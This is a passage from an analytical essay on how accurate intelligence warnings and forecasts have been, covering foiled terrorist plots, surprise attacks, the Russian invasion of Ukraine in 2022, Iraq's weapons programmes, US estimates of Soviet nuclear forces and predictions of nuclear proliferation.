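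Dahl's closest comparison is between two plots in New York in 1993. In February, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the agencies that had failed to prevent that attack stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, among other targets. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl argued that poor organisation could not explain the first failure, since the organisations had not changed. He thought the bombing had made officials look for similar groups and take warnings about them seriously. But the FBI also had an informant among the second group of plotters, and a single pair of cases is not enough to determine whether the informant or the change of attitude mattered more.

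### Foiled plots

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) also collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Dahl counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attackers neither killed any of their targets nor caused significant destruction. Fifteen attacks failed when attempted, the plotters called off another nine, and Dahl could not establish why 24 others failed. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128.

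Of these 128 plots, 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of them, while intercepted communications helped in 11 and the interrogation of detainees in seven. Dahl therefore argued that most successes came from learning exactly what the plotters were doing, and rejected the common view that agencies usually have the necessary information and fail only to connect it.

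Dahl acknowledged that he had selected on the outcome, since he had no successful attacks to compare with the failed ones. If informants were also present in three-quarters of the terrorist groups that carried out their attacks, the figure of 66 out of 89 would not be evidence that informants were useful. He later joined Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson in a project intended to fill this gap. According to *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, the project covers failed, foiled and successful jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017, 121 of them in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

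A list of foiled plots can also include exaggerated threats. In September 2002 the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp the year before. One of them had sent an email about a "very huge" meal, which investigators feared was code for an attack. President Bush described the arrests as breaking up an al-Qaeda cell, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. Dahl nevertheless used the case to illustrate how intelligence foils plots.

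Other cases are hard to classify because the government intervened early. In 2006 a shop assistant in New Jersey reported a video of men firing what looked like automatic rifles. The FBI placed two informants among the men, watched them for 15 months and arrested them when two tried to buy machine guns. Five were convicted of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix. Defence lawyers in such cases often argue that the informants led their clients into crime. Even if the men were determined to attack, nobody can know whether they would have succeeded, so a foiled plot is better evidence of intent than of capability.

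### Leaders who learned from a surprise

In *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott paired each of three surprise attacks with a later episode in the same war.

| First episode | Later episode | Result of the later episode |
|---|---|---|
| German invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Battle of Moscow, from October 1941 | Success |
| North Korean invasion of South Korea, June 1950 | Chinese intervention, autumn 1950 | Failure |
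| Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, 6 October 1973 | Egyptian offensive in Sinai, warning on 12 October 1973 | Success |

They attributed the different results mainly to the personalities of a few powerful men. A leader who strongly dislikes leaving questions open, a trait called need for cognitive closure, tends to ignore information that contradicts his first conclusion. A narcissistic leader resents criticism and distrusts the people who offer it. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted that captured Chinese soldiers were North Koreans. When it became obvious that Chinese units had entered Korea, he called them volunteers.

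Bar-Joseph argued that Wohlstetter's idea of signals lost in noise could not explain these failures. In each war, two officials had similar evidence and reached different conclusions. For example, Stalin dismissed the danger in 1941, while General Georgy Zhukov did not. This is a good argument against blaming the evidence alone. But when officials disagree, one of them will usually have been right, and that does not show that the one who was wrong had an unusual personality.

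The two Soviet cases involve errors in opposite directions. In June 1941 Stalin underestimated the danger of a German attack. Later that year he correctly gave up an exaggerated fear of Japan when he came to accept intelligence that it did not intend to attack Siberia, which allowed him to move troops west to defend Moscow. Jeffrey Friedman, a reviewer in the roundtable, noted that recognising that an attack will not come is a different task from recognising that one will.

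Friedman also doubted that the Korean pair was a fair test of learning, because MacArthur bore little personal responsibility for the first surprise, which shocked most American analysts. It therefore gave him no clear lesson about his own judgement. Another reviewer, Joshua Rovner, observed that the authors could have blamed Stalin's narcissism if he had erred again before the Battle of Moscow. To explain his success, they had to add another motive, his fear of making a second mistake.

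Leaders may also judge better after a surprise because the war has started. Suppose certain troop movements are ten times as common before an attack as at other times. An analyst who put the chance of attack at 1 percent in peacetime should raise her estimate to about 9 percent when she sees them. If she started at 50 percent because the countries were already fighting, she should raise it to about 91 percent. Bar-Joseph noted that victims were unprepared in all the cases where a surprise attack began a war, but were often ready for attacks during one. The higher starting estimate could produce this difference even if no one learned from failure or changed how they interpreted evidence.

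### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine allows a different comparison, because several governments were judging Russia at the same time before it invaded on 24 February 2022. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) compiles many of their assessments.

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | US intelligence, in White House briefings | A significant attack was likely, and Russia believed it could take Kyiv in 72 hours |
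| December 2021 | US intelligence | Russia had 70,000 troops in place and could deploy up to 175,000 for an offensive in early 2022; Putin had not yet decided |
| Late January 2022 | Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | The build-up was psychological pressure |
| Late January 2022 | Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service | Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to |
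| February 2022 | Estonia's foreign intelligence service | Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February |
| 18 February 2022 | US President Joe Biden | He was "convinced" that Russia would attack within days |
| Until 23 February 2022 | French military intelligence | Russia had other options, and any attack would probably wait for better weather |

Kahl's January statement was close to the American view at the time, so it was not an error in itself. But shortly before the invasion, he reportedly told the CIA's director, William Burns, that it would not happen. Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began. The French changed their minds only on the evening before the attack, after receiving intelligence from NATO allies.

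The British and Americans had very good evidence. US officials said their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. British officials noticed that important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition after the September 2021 Zapad exercise, and the Americans watched medical supplies, including blood, move towards the border. Some European officials saw alarming intelligence but still thought an invasion would be too costly for Putin to attempt. Gustafson and colleagues attribute the French error to mirror imaging. But US allies may not have seen all the evidence behind the American conclusions, so better information may explain part of the difference in judgment.

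American forecasts of the date were less accurate. US officials thought Russia would probably invade on 20 January, and Biden told allies that the invasion could come on 16 February. Scoring each date separately would produce two false alarms, even though both forecasts were based on a correct judgement of Russia's intent. The wrong dates also made the warnings easier to doubt. Kahl later said that the British and Americans had got the timing right after getting it wrong earlier.

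Zelensky's public statements are poor evidence of his beliefs, because he had reasons to sound calm. In January he complained to Biden that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, at an estimated cost to Ukraine of more than $15 billion. He also feared that people would flee. But an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky said that he, too, had thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas, in the east, and thought the Russian force north of Kyiv was a diversion, too small to isolate and capture the city. The force did try to take Kyiv, though they were right that it was unable to.

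Many analysts who predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine overrated the Russian army. US officials thought it could overwhelm Ukraine's forces relatively quickly, with 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers killed. By August 2023 they privately estimated that 120,000 had died, though the war had lasted much longer than they first assumed. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. The US officials did not overrate every aspect of Russia's power, since they expected it to have difficulty holding the territory it took.

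Part of the error was underestimating Ukraine. Scott Berrier, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called that "a bad assessment". Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the Afghan government's rapid collapse in August 2021 may have made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about another partner. They also note that US intelligence knew less about Ukraine than about Russia.

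Putin made the same mistakes as the Americans. He expected little resistance, and his forces had too few supplies for an operation longer than four days. Some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Analysts who shared Putin's view of the Russian army could more easily imagine why he would invade, so their error about its capability may have helped them judge his intent correctly.

The British and American governments published much of their intelligence. Euronews (2022) reported that this included maps of the expected invasion and possible dates. Because the warnings did not deter Putin, the invasion went ahead and showed that they were right. A build-up in the spring of 2021 had also raised fears of war, but no invasion followed. If Putin had withdrawn his troops again in February 2022, critics could have accused the two governments of a second false alarm.

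Governments also responded unevenly to the warning. A former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that the toughest sanctions and most of the arms came only after the invasion. Gustafson and colleagues say the warning helped earlier, for example by strengthening the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank weapons. The episode fits Dahl's claim that a precise warning needs a receptive audience, but it doesn't fully test his theory, because even a receptive government in Kyiv might not have been able to prevent the attack.

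### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

US agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War partly because they did not know how Iraq was enriching uranium. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been building calutrons, a type of large electromagnetic machine that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Analysts looking for more modern equipment could miss much of the programme.

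The discovery made later evidence harder to interpret. If inspectors found no weapons, Iraq might have none or might have hidden them well. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little new information to help them tell these possibilities apart.

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. Most agencies thought Iraq could build a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. One piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

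The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. But it concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once international sanctions ended, and had kept his capabilities ambiguous partly to deter Iran. The agencies had therefore judged his intentions more accurately than his capabilities.

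They were also fairly restrained about whether he would attack the United States. The estimate said he appeared to be avoiding terrorist attacks on Americans for the time being because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. Analysts thought he might change his mind if he believed an invasion threatened his rule. Readers who remember only the false claims about weapons may wrongly assume the analysts also predicted an unprovoked attack.

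Bar-Joseph cites the Iraqi failure as a warning against relying too heavily on technical collection, and argues for more human sources. But one of the most damaging sources in 2002 was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who invented an account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. US agencies relied heavily on his account. A well-placed, honest informant would have helped, but the agencies had trouble telling which informants were honest.

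### Whether analysts underrate intent and overrate capability

Ukraine in 2022 suggests that analysts doubt an adversary's willingness to attack but exaggerate the strength of its forces. The table checks this rule against several assessments. Its first column of judgements covers the intent to attack or, in Iraq's case, to acquire weapons.

| Assessment | Intent | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's command on China, 1950 | Underestimated | Underestimated |
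| United States on Iraq's army, 1990–91 | Underestimated before the invasion of Kuwait | Overestimated before the ground war |
| United States on Iraq's nuclear programme, 1990 | Broadly understood | Underestimated |
| United States on Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Partly right; programmes wrongly thought active | Overestimated |
| United States and Britain on Russia, 2022 | Right | Overestimated |
| French military intelligence on Russia, 2022 | Underestimated | Cost of conquest judged fairly accurately |
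| Ukrainian leaders on Russia, 2022 | Underestimated | Right that the northern force could not take Kyiv |

Only the assessment of Iraq's army clearly fits both halves of the rule, though the German view of Russia may fit too. In four of the five surprise attacks described earlier, officials underestimated some part of the attacker's capability, and they overestimated it in none of the five. The rule therefore does not hold in general, although these cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often it fails. Choosing cases in which an attack came also favours the rule's first half.

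Errors about capability seem to depend on what analysts were trying to measure. In 1991 American commanders prepared for thousands of casualties against Iraq's large and visible army, which collapsed within about 100 hours of the start of the ground war. In the same year inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme that the agencies had underestimated. Analysts may overrate forces whose weapons they can count and underrate hidden programmes or unfamiliar methods. But the 2002 assessment of Iraq does not fit this pattern, because it overestimated hidden weapons programmes.

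## Forecasts of Soviet weapons compared with later counts

US intelligence agencies forecast the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal almost every year from the mid-1950s to 1991, so researchers can score long runs of forecasts instead of only the few that came before a disaster. The arsenal is also a good test of the idea that analysts overrate forces they can count, because American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos starting in 1961.

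### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. US agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had four by then, according to Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator who wrote the agency's history of these forecasts.

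The lead that Americans expected the Soviet Union to gain became known as the missile gap. Army and Navy intelligence gave lower and more accurate figures than the CIA, and Air Force intelligence gave the highest. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast up to 1,150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965, when there were 209. The forecasts differed partly because the agencies disagreed about the reason for a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the Soviets had finished testing and were already deploying the missile, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the high figures more believable by boasting that his country would turn out ICBMs like sausages. Satellite photographs settled the dispute in 1961.

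In the mid-1950s the agencies had made a similar mistake about heavy bombers. They expected 700 to 800, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, not counting some that it used as tankers.

By contrast, American analysts underestimated the Soviet weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. They thought the Soviet force of medium bombers would level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the number eventually reached 709. Garthoff blames mirror imaging. The analysts thought mainly about a war between the two superpowers' homelands and regarded Europe as peripheral, but Soviet leaders faced NATO nuclear forces close to their own territory.

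The public remembered the missile gap but not the underestimates. By the early 1970s, critics of US defence policy often claimed that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response, and so was in an arms race with itself.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim. He searched the US Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 for all long-range forecasts of how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would have. He left out short-range forecasts because they mostly concerned launchers that the Soviets had already begun to build. He found 51 long-range forecasts for dates up to mid-1972, each with a low and a high figure, and compared them with official counts made after those dates.

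| Weapon | Forecasts | Low figure above actual | Midpoint above actual | High figure above actual | Midpoint divided by actual, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| All | 51 | 0 | 2 | 9 | |

The actual number of weapons was above the forecast range in 42 of the 51 cases and never below it. Even the high ends of the ICBM forecasts averaged 80 percent of the actual number. Wohlstetter averaged plain ratios instead of log ratios, which tends to make forecasts look too high, so this choice cannot have produced his finding that they were too low.

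The ratio of 0.67 for ICBMs makes the forecasts look better than they were, because each forecast total included missiles the Americans already knew about. Suppose the Soviets have 500 launchers finished or under construction, analysts forecast 667, and the force grows to 1,000. The analysts have predicted two-thirds of the total but only 167 of the 500 new launchers, or one-third of the increase. Wohlstetter made this correction for the real forecasts and allowed seven months for new information to reach the forecasters. The midpoints then averaged 0.33 of the actual increase in ICBMs and 0.47 of the increase in submarine-launched missiles.

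For launchers the Soviets had already started building, the forecasters' estimates averaged only 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine-launched missiles. But they misjudged how many more launchers Soviet leaders would order. They also misjudged Soviet plans for bombers, repeatedly expecting the Soviets to retire old aircraft that stayed in service. Most of the error in these forecasts of force size came from misjudging intent rather than capability.

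### How far the result can be trusted

If the 51 forecasts had been independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, the chance of two or fewer midpoints being too high would be less than one in a trillion. But the forecasts overlap in time and concern one adversary. All 11 ICBM forecasts, for example, depended on when the Soviet build-up would stop. If we count the forecasts for each of the four types of weapon as a single judgement, all four judgements erred in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The table is therefore strong evidence that US officials underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, but weak evidence that they had a lasting habit of doing so.

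The choice of years also affects the result. The first forecast Wohlstetter examined dates from February 1962, a few months after satellite photographs had discredited the missile gap, so he left out the worst overestimates. He could not yet check forecasts for the later 1970s.

The "actual" numbers are themselves US estimates, and they vary. Wohlstetter puts the Soviet ICBM force at 570 in mid-1967 and Garthoff at nearly 700. The forecast of February 1962 was for 350 to 650 ICBMs at that date, so its high figure was above Wohlstetter's count but below Garthoff's. In a memorandum of April 1972, reprinted in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett 2001), the CIA counted 968 ICBM launchers at the end of 1968. Garthoff gives only 858 for mid-1969, although the force was growing. The memorandum's total of 1,527 for April 1972 would be 8 percent lower without the 120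 launchers that the Soviets probably intended for targets in Europe and Asia. Such differences could change whether a few of the high figures count as too high or too low, but they are too small to explain why the midpoints of the forecasts averaged a third below the actual number of ICBMs.

A more serious objection is that Wohlstetter used a politician's public statements instead of intelligence estimates. He preferred the statements because they gave precise numbers and the Secretary used them to justify defence programmes. The Secretary had also said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the national intelligence estimates. If so, the secret estimates should have been at least as low. We can check this for ICBMs using Garthoff's history, and the table also includes the earlier estimates.

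| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 200 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 200 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
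| October 1967 | 1,000–1,300 by 1972 | 1,527 (April) |

The secret estimates erred in the same direction as the public statements, so the Secretary's politics cannot be the main explanation. The Air Force's interest in a large Soviet threat cannot explain these errors either. In 1964 the Air Force thought the other agencies' forecast for mid-1970 was too low, but its own forecast of 600 to 900 launchers was also far below the 1,371 the Soviets had by then.

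The forecasts rose as the Soviet force grew, but the analysts kept expecting it to level off soon. According to the Wilson Center, officials in the Johnson administration and the intelligence agencies began to see the estimates as a problem in the mid-1960s, partly because of this unexpected growth. In January 1968 the Secretary of Defense reported that the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had risen from 340 to 720 in a year, and predicted that the growth would slow. By November 1970 the analysts were so uncertain that their alternative forecasts ranged from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. That range included the eventual number, but Garthoff thinks it was too wide to be very useful.

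### The CIA's reviews of 1976 and 1989

Two internal reviews, both in Haines and Leggett's collection, cover later forecasts and more kinds of weapons. In *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating* (February 1976), Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan examined the national estimates of Soviet strategic forces from 1966 to 1975. They judged the forecasts in prose rather than scoring each one, so their review shows the direction of many errors but not the average size.

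The reviewers found that analysts usually identified the main features of a new weapon soon after the Soviets began to test it. They were more critical of the long-range forecasts. The estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. Yet in the same period analysts overestimated how widely the Soviets would deploy defences against ballistic missiles. Garthoff reports that some estimates in the late 1960s allowed for up to 7,000 launchers. In April 1972 the Soviets had 64, all of them around Moscow, and in May a treaty with the United States restricted any further deployment. The reviewers thought analysts had made this mistake because the Soviets had previously spent heavily on defences with major weaknesses.

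The reviewers concluded that forecasts of the threat to Minuteman, the main American ICBM, had erred in both directions. Analysts had expected Soviet missiles to become highly accurate sooner than they did, but had underestimated how much weight and how many warheads those missiles would carry.

Hewitt, Ashton and Milligan judged old forecasts against what the agencies believed in 1976, and some of those beliefs were still uncertain. From 1977 to 1980, analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and did not discover the mistake until 1983. A reviewer using the same method in 1980 would have compared earlier forecasts with figures that were too high, and so could have found underestimates where there were none.

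In *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (April 1989), CIA analysts reviewed forecasts from the early 1960s to the 1980s. They used three main measures, which gave different results.

The first was the number of missile launchers and bombers. Forecasts were far too high in the early 1960s and too low in the mid-1960s, but accurate throughout the 1970s. The improvement is weak evidence of skill, because the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, capped missile launchers and made their number much easier to predict.

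The second measure was the number of warheads, which mattered more once one missile could carry several and aim them at different targets. The ranges forecast from 1970 to 1977 included the actual number. In the mid-1970s this was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each submarine-launched missile as the Soviets deployed, but they also expected the Soviets to introduce new missiles much faster than they did. Garthoff, drawing on the full review, reports that from 1978 to 1985 even the low end of each year's range was too high.

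The third measure is the pace of modernisation. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones, even in the forecasts that assumed low Soviet effort. In 1975 analysts predicted that over 90 percent of Soviet missiles and bombers would be new by 1985, but the actual figure was less than 60 percent. In 1985, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict* predicted that the Soviets would replace nearly all their intercontinental weapons by the mid-1990s. The CIA reviewers noted in 1989 that only about a tenth of the ICBM force was new, although more than a third of the forecast's ten years had passed. The Soviet Union broke up before the ten years were over.

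The reviewers also compared the predicted and actual dates on which 17 weapon systems had entered service since 1970. Analysts had predicted six dates accurately, ten too early and one too late. If early and late errors were equally likely and independent, a split as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But the errors were not fully independent, because the Soviets slowed several programmes to comply with arms control limits. The reviewers also blamed technical problems in the programmes and the analysts' poor understanding of what the Soviet military wanted.

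The forecasts for individual weapons often looked reasonable but added up to an implausible total. Garthoff recounts that CIA analysts noticed this in 1982. The Soviet Union could not have built all the forecast weapons without a huge and very unlikely increase in spending, but the analysts could not tell which programmes it would cut. By 1986 they had a method for correcting the total by running thousands of simulations of possible delays and reductions. The head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis proposed explaining the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the proposal failed and the overestimates continued.

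### Why the errors changed direction

Garthoff attributes the high forecasts around 1960 mainly to missing information and worst-case assumptions. But worst-case assumptions would not have led analysts to underestimate the missile build-up that followed, and by then they had much better photographs.

Garthoff attributes those low forecasts to analysts' belief that a few hundred ICBMs would be enough to deter an American attack and that the Soviets would want little more. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reports that analysts spent most of the 1960s looking for a way to judge the growth of the ICBM force. Many were inclined to think the Soviets wanted supremacy, but the board responsible for the national estimates doubted that the Soviets could hope for a decisive lead. The board may have been right about that and still have underestimated how many missiles the Soviets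 would build. The United States also wanted to deter an attack, and it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. In this case, analysts would have made a better forecast by mirror imaging, which means assuming that the Soviets would do as Americans did.

Wohlstetter suggested that embarrassment over the previous mistake was another cause. In his account, the underestimates of the 1960s were partly a reaction to the missile gap, which was itself partly a reaction to an earlier underestimate of when the Soviets could test an ICBM. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar swings. The later record gives the idea some support. CIA reviewers found that analysts in the 1970s had used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to future deployment, but the Soviets never deployed missiles that quickly again. The analysts may have been overcorrecting, or they may have assumed that the recent past would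 continue.

An estimate can also go from much too low to too high while barely changing. Throughout the early and mid-1950s, US agencies estimated the Soviet armed forces at between 4 and 4.5 million men. The actual number rose from less than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to about 3.6 million by 1960, when the US estimate was still 4.3 million. Explaining this reversal doesn't require a change in the analysts' caution or bias, since they had weak evidence about how many men most Soviet divisions contained.

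The table summarises the direction of the main errors in all these sources.

| Forecasts made in | Too low | Too high | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–61 | Medium bombers; medium- and intermediate-range missiles | Heavy bombers; ICBMs after Sputnik | First ICBM deployment, before Sputnik |
| 1962–69 | ICBMs; submarine-launched missiles; bombers kept in service | Missile defences | Launchers already under construction |
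| 1970–77 | Warheads per submarine-launched missile | Pace of modernisation, from 1974 | Launchers; total warheads |
| 1978–86 | Share of the economy spent on defence | Warheads; missile accuracy, until 1983; pace of modernisation; growth of defence spending | |

Analysts therefore showed no general tendency to underestimate the Soviet Union. Their errors on ICBMs changed direction between decades, and in each period they overestimated some things while underestimating others. They did make systematic errors about particular quantities over shorter periods, underestimating ICBM numbers for much of the 1960s and overestimating modernisation in every estimate for 13 years. An average over the whole record would depend mostly on which weapons and years a researcher included.

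This makes it hard to correct for past errors. Someone who read Wohlstetter's article in 1974 might have concluded that future forecasts of Soviet forces should be raised by about half. But Wohlstetter thought officials sometimes overestimated the Soviets and sometimes underestimated them, and he warned against swinging to the opposite extreme. Team B, the outside panel of 1976, was less cautious. Its mandate, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested. The panel was right that earlier estimates had missed much of the Soviet build-up, but it expected underestimation to continue just as many of the errors were turning into overestimates. It forecast that the Soviets would have 500 Backfires, a new medium bomber, by 1984, but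 they had 235.

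## Estimates of foreign nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. US intelligence agencies had considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and 1953 the most probable. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recalls that Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the American bomb, expected the Soviets to need 20 years. President Harry Truman thought they would never build one.

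In a later book Houghton blamed the way American intelligence was organised. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, he argued that a single centralised operation under Groves produced valuable intelligence on Nazi Germany's programme, while the effort against the Soviet Union was not centralised in that way. Poor organisation can explain why analysts knew little about the Soviet programme, but not why the dates they predicted were too late rather than too early. Groves had experience of running the German operation, yet his own forecast was wrong by some sixteen years.

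The Soviet bomb is one case, which scholars remember because the error was large. Several researchers have since scored whole series of nuclear estimates, and they disagree about whether analysts usually overestimate or underestimate foreign programmes.

### Predictions of who would want the bomb

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined US estimates, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He set aside 54 judgements that were too vague to score and reports that close to 80 percent of the remaining 199 were correct. He counted a judgement as correct if analysts gave an event more than a 50 percent chance and it happened in the period they specified, or if they gave it less than a 50 percent chance and it did not.

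The average conceals a sudden improvement. The counts below follow from percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Estimates written in | Predicted that a state would seek weapons: right | Wrong (false positives) | Predicted that it would not: right | Wrong (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 43 | 8 | 92 | 13 |

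In 1957 and 1958, analysts' predictions that a state would seek nuclear weapons were right only 44 percent of the time. Overall, the analysts were right in 21 of 43 cases, fewer than the 25 they would have got right by predicting that no other state would seek weapons. From 1960 to 1966, their predictions that a state would seek weapons were right 84 percent of the time. They were right in 135 of 156 cases overall, compared with the 100 they would have got right by always predicting that a state would not seek weapons.

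The direction of error changed too. If we treat each judgement as a yes or no, the signed error was −33 percentage points in the 1950s, which is severe threat inflation, and +3 points in the 1960s, a slight underestimate. But the later estimates show no clear bias, because a split at least as uneven as their 13 false negatives to 8 false positives would occur by chance about four times in ten. The evidence for inflation in the 1950s is also weaker than it appears, because all 43 judgements come from two estimates.

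In the 1950s, analysts wrongly predicted at least twice that each of seven countries would seek nuclear weapons: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Six were American allies, which Washington could pressure, so some of the predictions may have proved wrong because they led Washington to intervene. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, for example, argues that the United States thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions. If he is right, the ambitions that analysts suspected in 1958 were real.

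Miller thinks the estimates improved because the agencies learned from their mistakes. Internal reviewers of the 1958 estimate complained that field reports contained too little about politics in the countries concerned, and the State Department asked its missions for more. Estimates then improved by far the most for the countries that the agencies had marked for closer attention in 1958. After adjusting for other differences, Miller found that the share of correct judgements rose by about 70 percentage points for these countries, compared with an uncertain 14 points for the others. The Brier score for the marked countries fell from 0.52 to 0.07, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

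Satellites do not explain this improvement well. The Corona satellites, which the United States introduced in 1959, observed nuclear sites mainly in countries such as China, India and Israel, whereas the estimates improved for Western Europe and Japan. A general decline in alarm is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the agencies marked the countries they suspected most, those countries also had the most false positives to correct, so their estimates would have improved most as alarm declined, even without better reporting.

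### Friends and adversaries

Miller's data provide less evidence about adversaries than the total number of judgements suggests. At most 33 judgements concern states that he classed as adversaries of the United States, while 40 concern West Germany and Japan. Those adversaries were China, the members of the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance), Indonesia in 1966, and Egypt from 1963 to 1966. The data exclude the Soviet Union because it already had the bomb.

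Miller ran a regression on 187 of the judgements to estimate the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. In his model of false negatives, the coefficient for adversaries is −0.245, with a standard error of 0.094. This means that a judgement about an adversary was about 25 percentage points less likely to miss a weapons effort than a comparable judgement about another state, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 43 points. This appears to contradict the idea that analysts underestimate their enemies' ambitions.

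The result depends on very few cases. Analysts made only two errors of any kind about these adversaries, both about China. Most of the other judgements were about Soviet allies such as Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which had little prospect of building a bomb without Moscow's consent. Analysts can miss a weapons programme only where one exists, so their perfect record on Czechoslovakia is weak evidence that they can detect a determined enemy's programme.

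The model is also fragile. It explains 8 percent of the variation in false negatives, and it predicts a negative probability of error for some autocratic adversaries. When Miller compared each country only with itself at other dates, the estimated effect of being an adversary on the probability of a correct judgement changed from +0.15 to −1.72, which is impossible because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Hardly any country became an adversary or stopped being one during the period, so there was almost no data for estimating the effect this way. The regression is some evidence that Americans did not overlook China's nuclear ambitions, but it cannot support a general rule about adversaries.

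### Predictions of how many states would get it

Jonas Schneider, a researcher at ETH Zurich, judged the same agencies more harshly in a chapter of *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), edited by Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty. He took 12 declassified US surveys of worldwide proliferation, written between 1957 and 1991, and gave each a single overall score by comparing the states predicted to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, usually within ten years, with those that did. No survey was right about every country. Eight strongly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

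The two men's findings largely agree for the years they both studied. Schneider also found large overestimates in the 1950s, and he judged three of the five surveys from the 1960s slightly too low. His general conclusion that US agencies overpredict proliferation therefore depends heavily on five surveys from 1974 onwards, all of which he thought too high. Only two of these date from after 1975, because the government has released few from that period.

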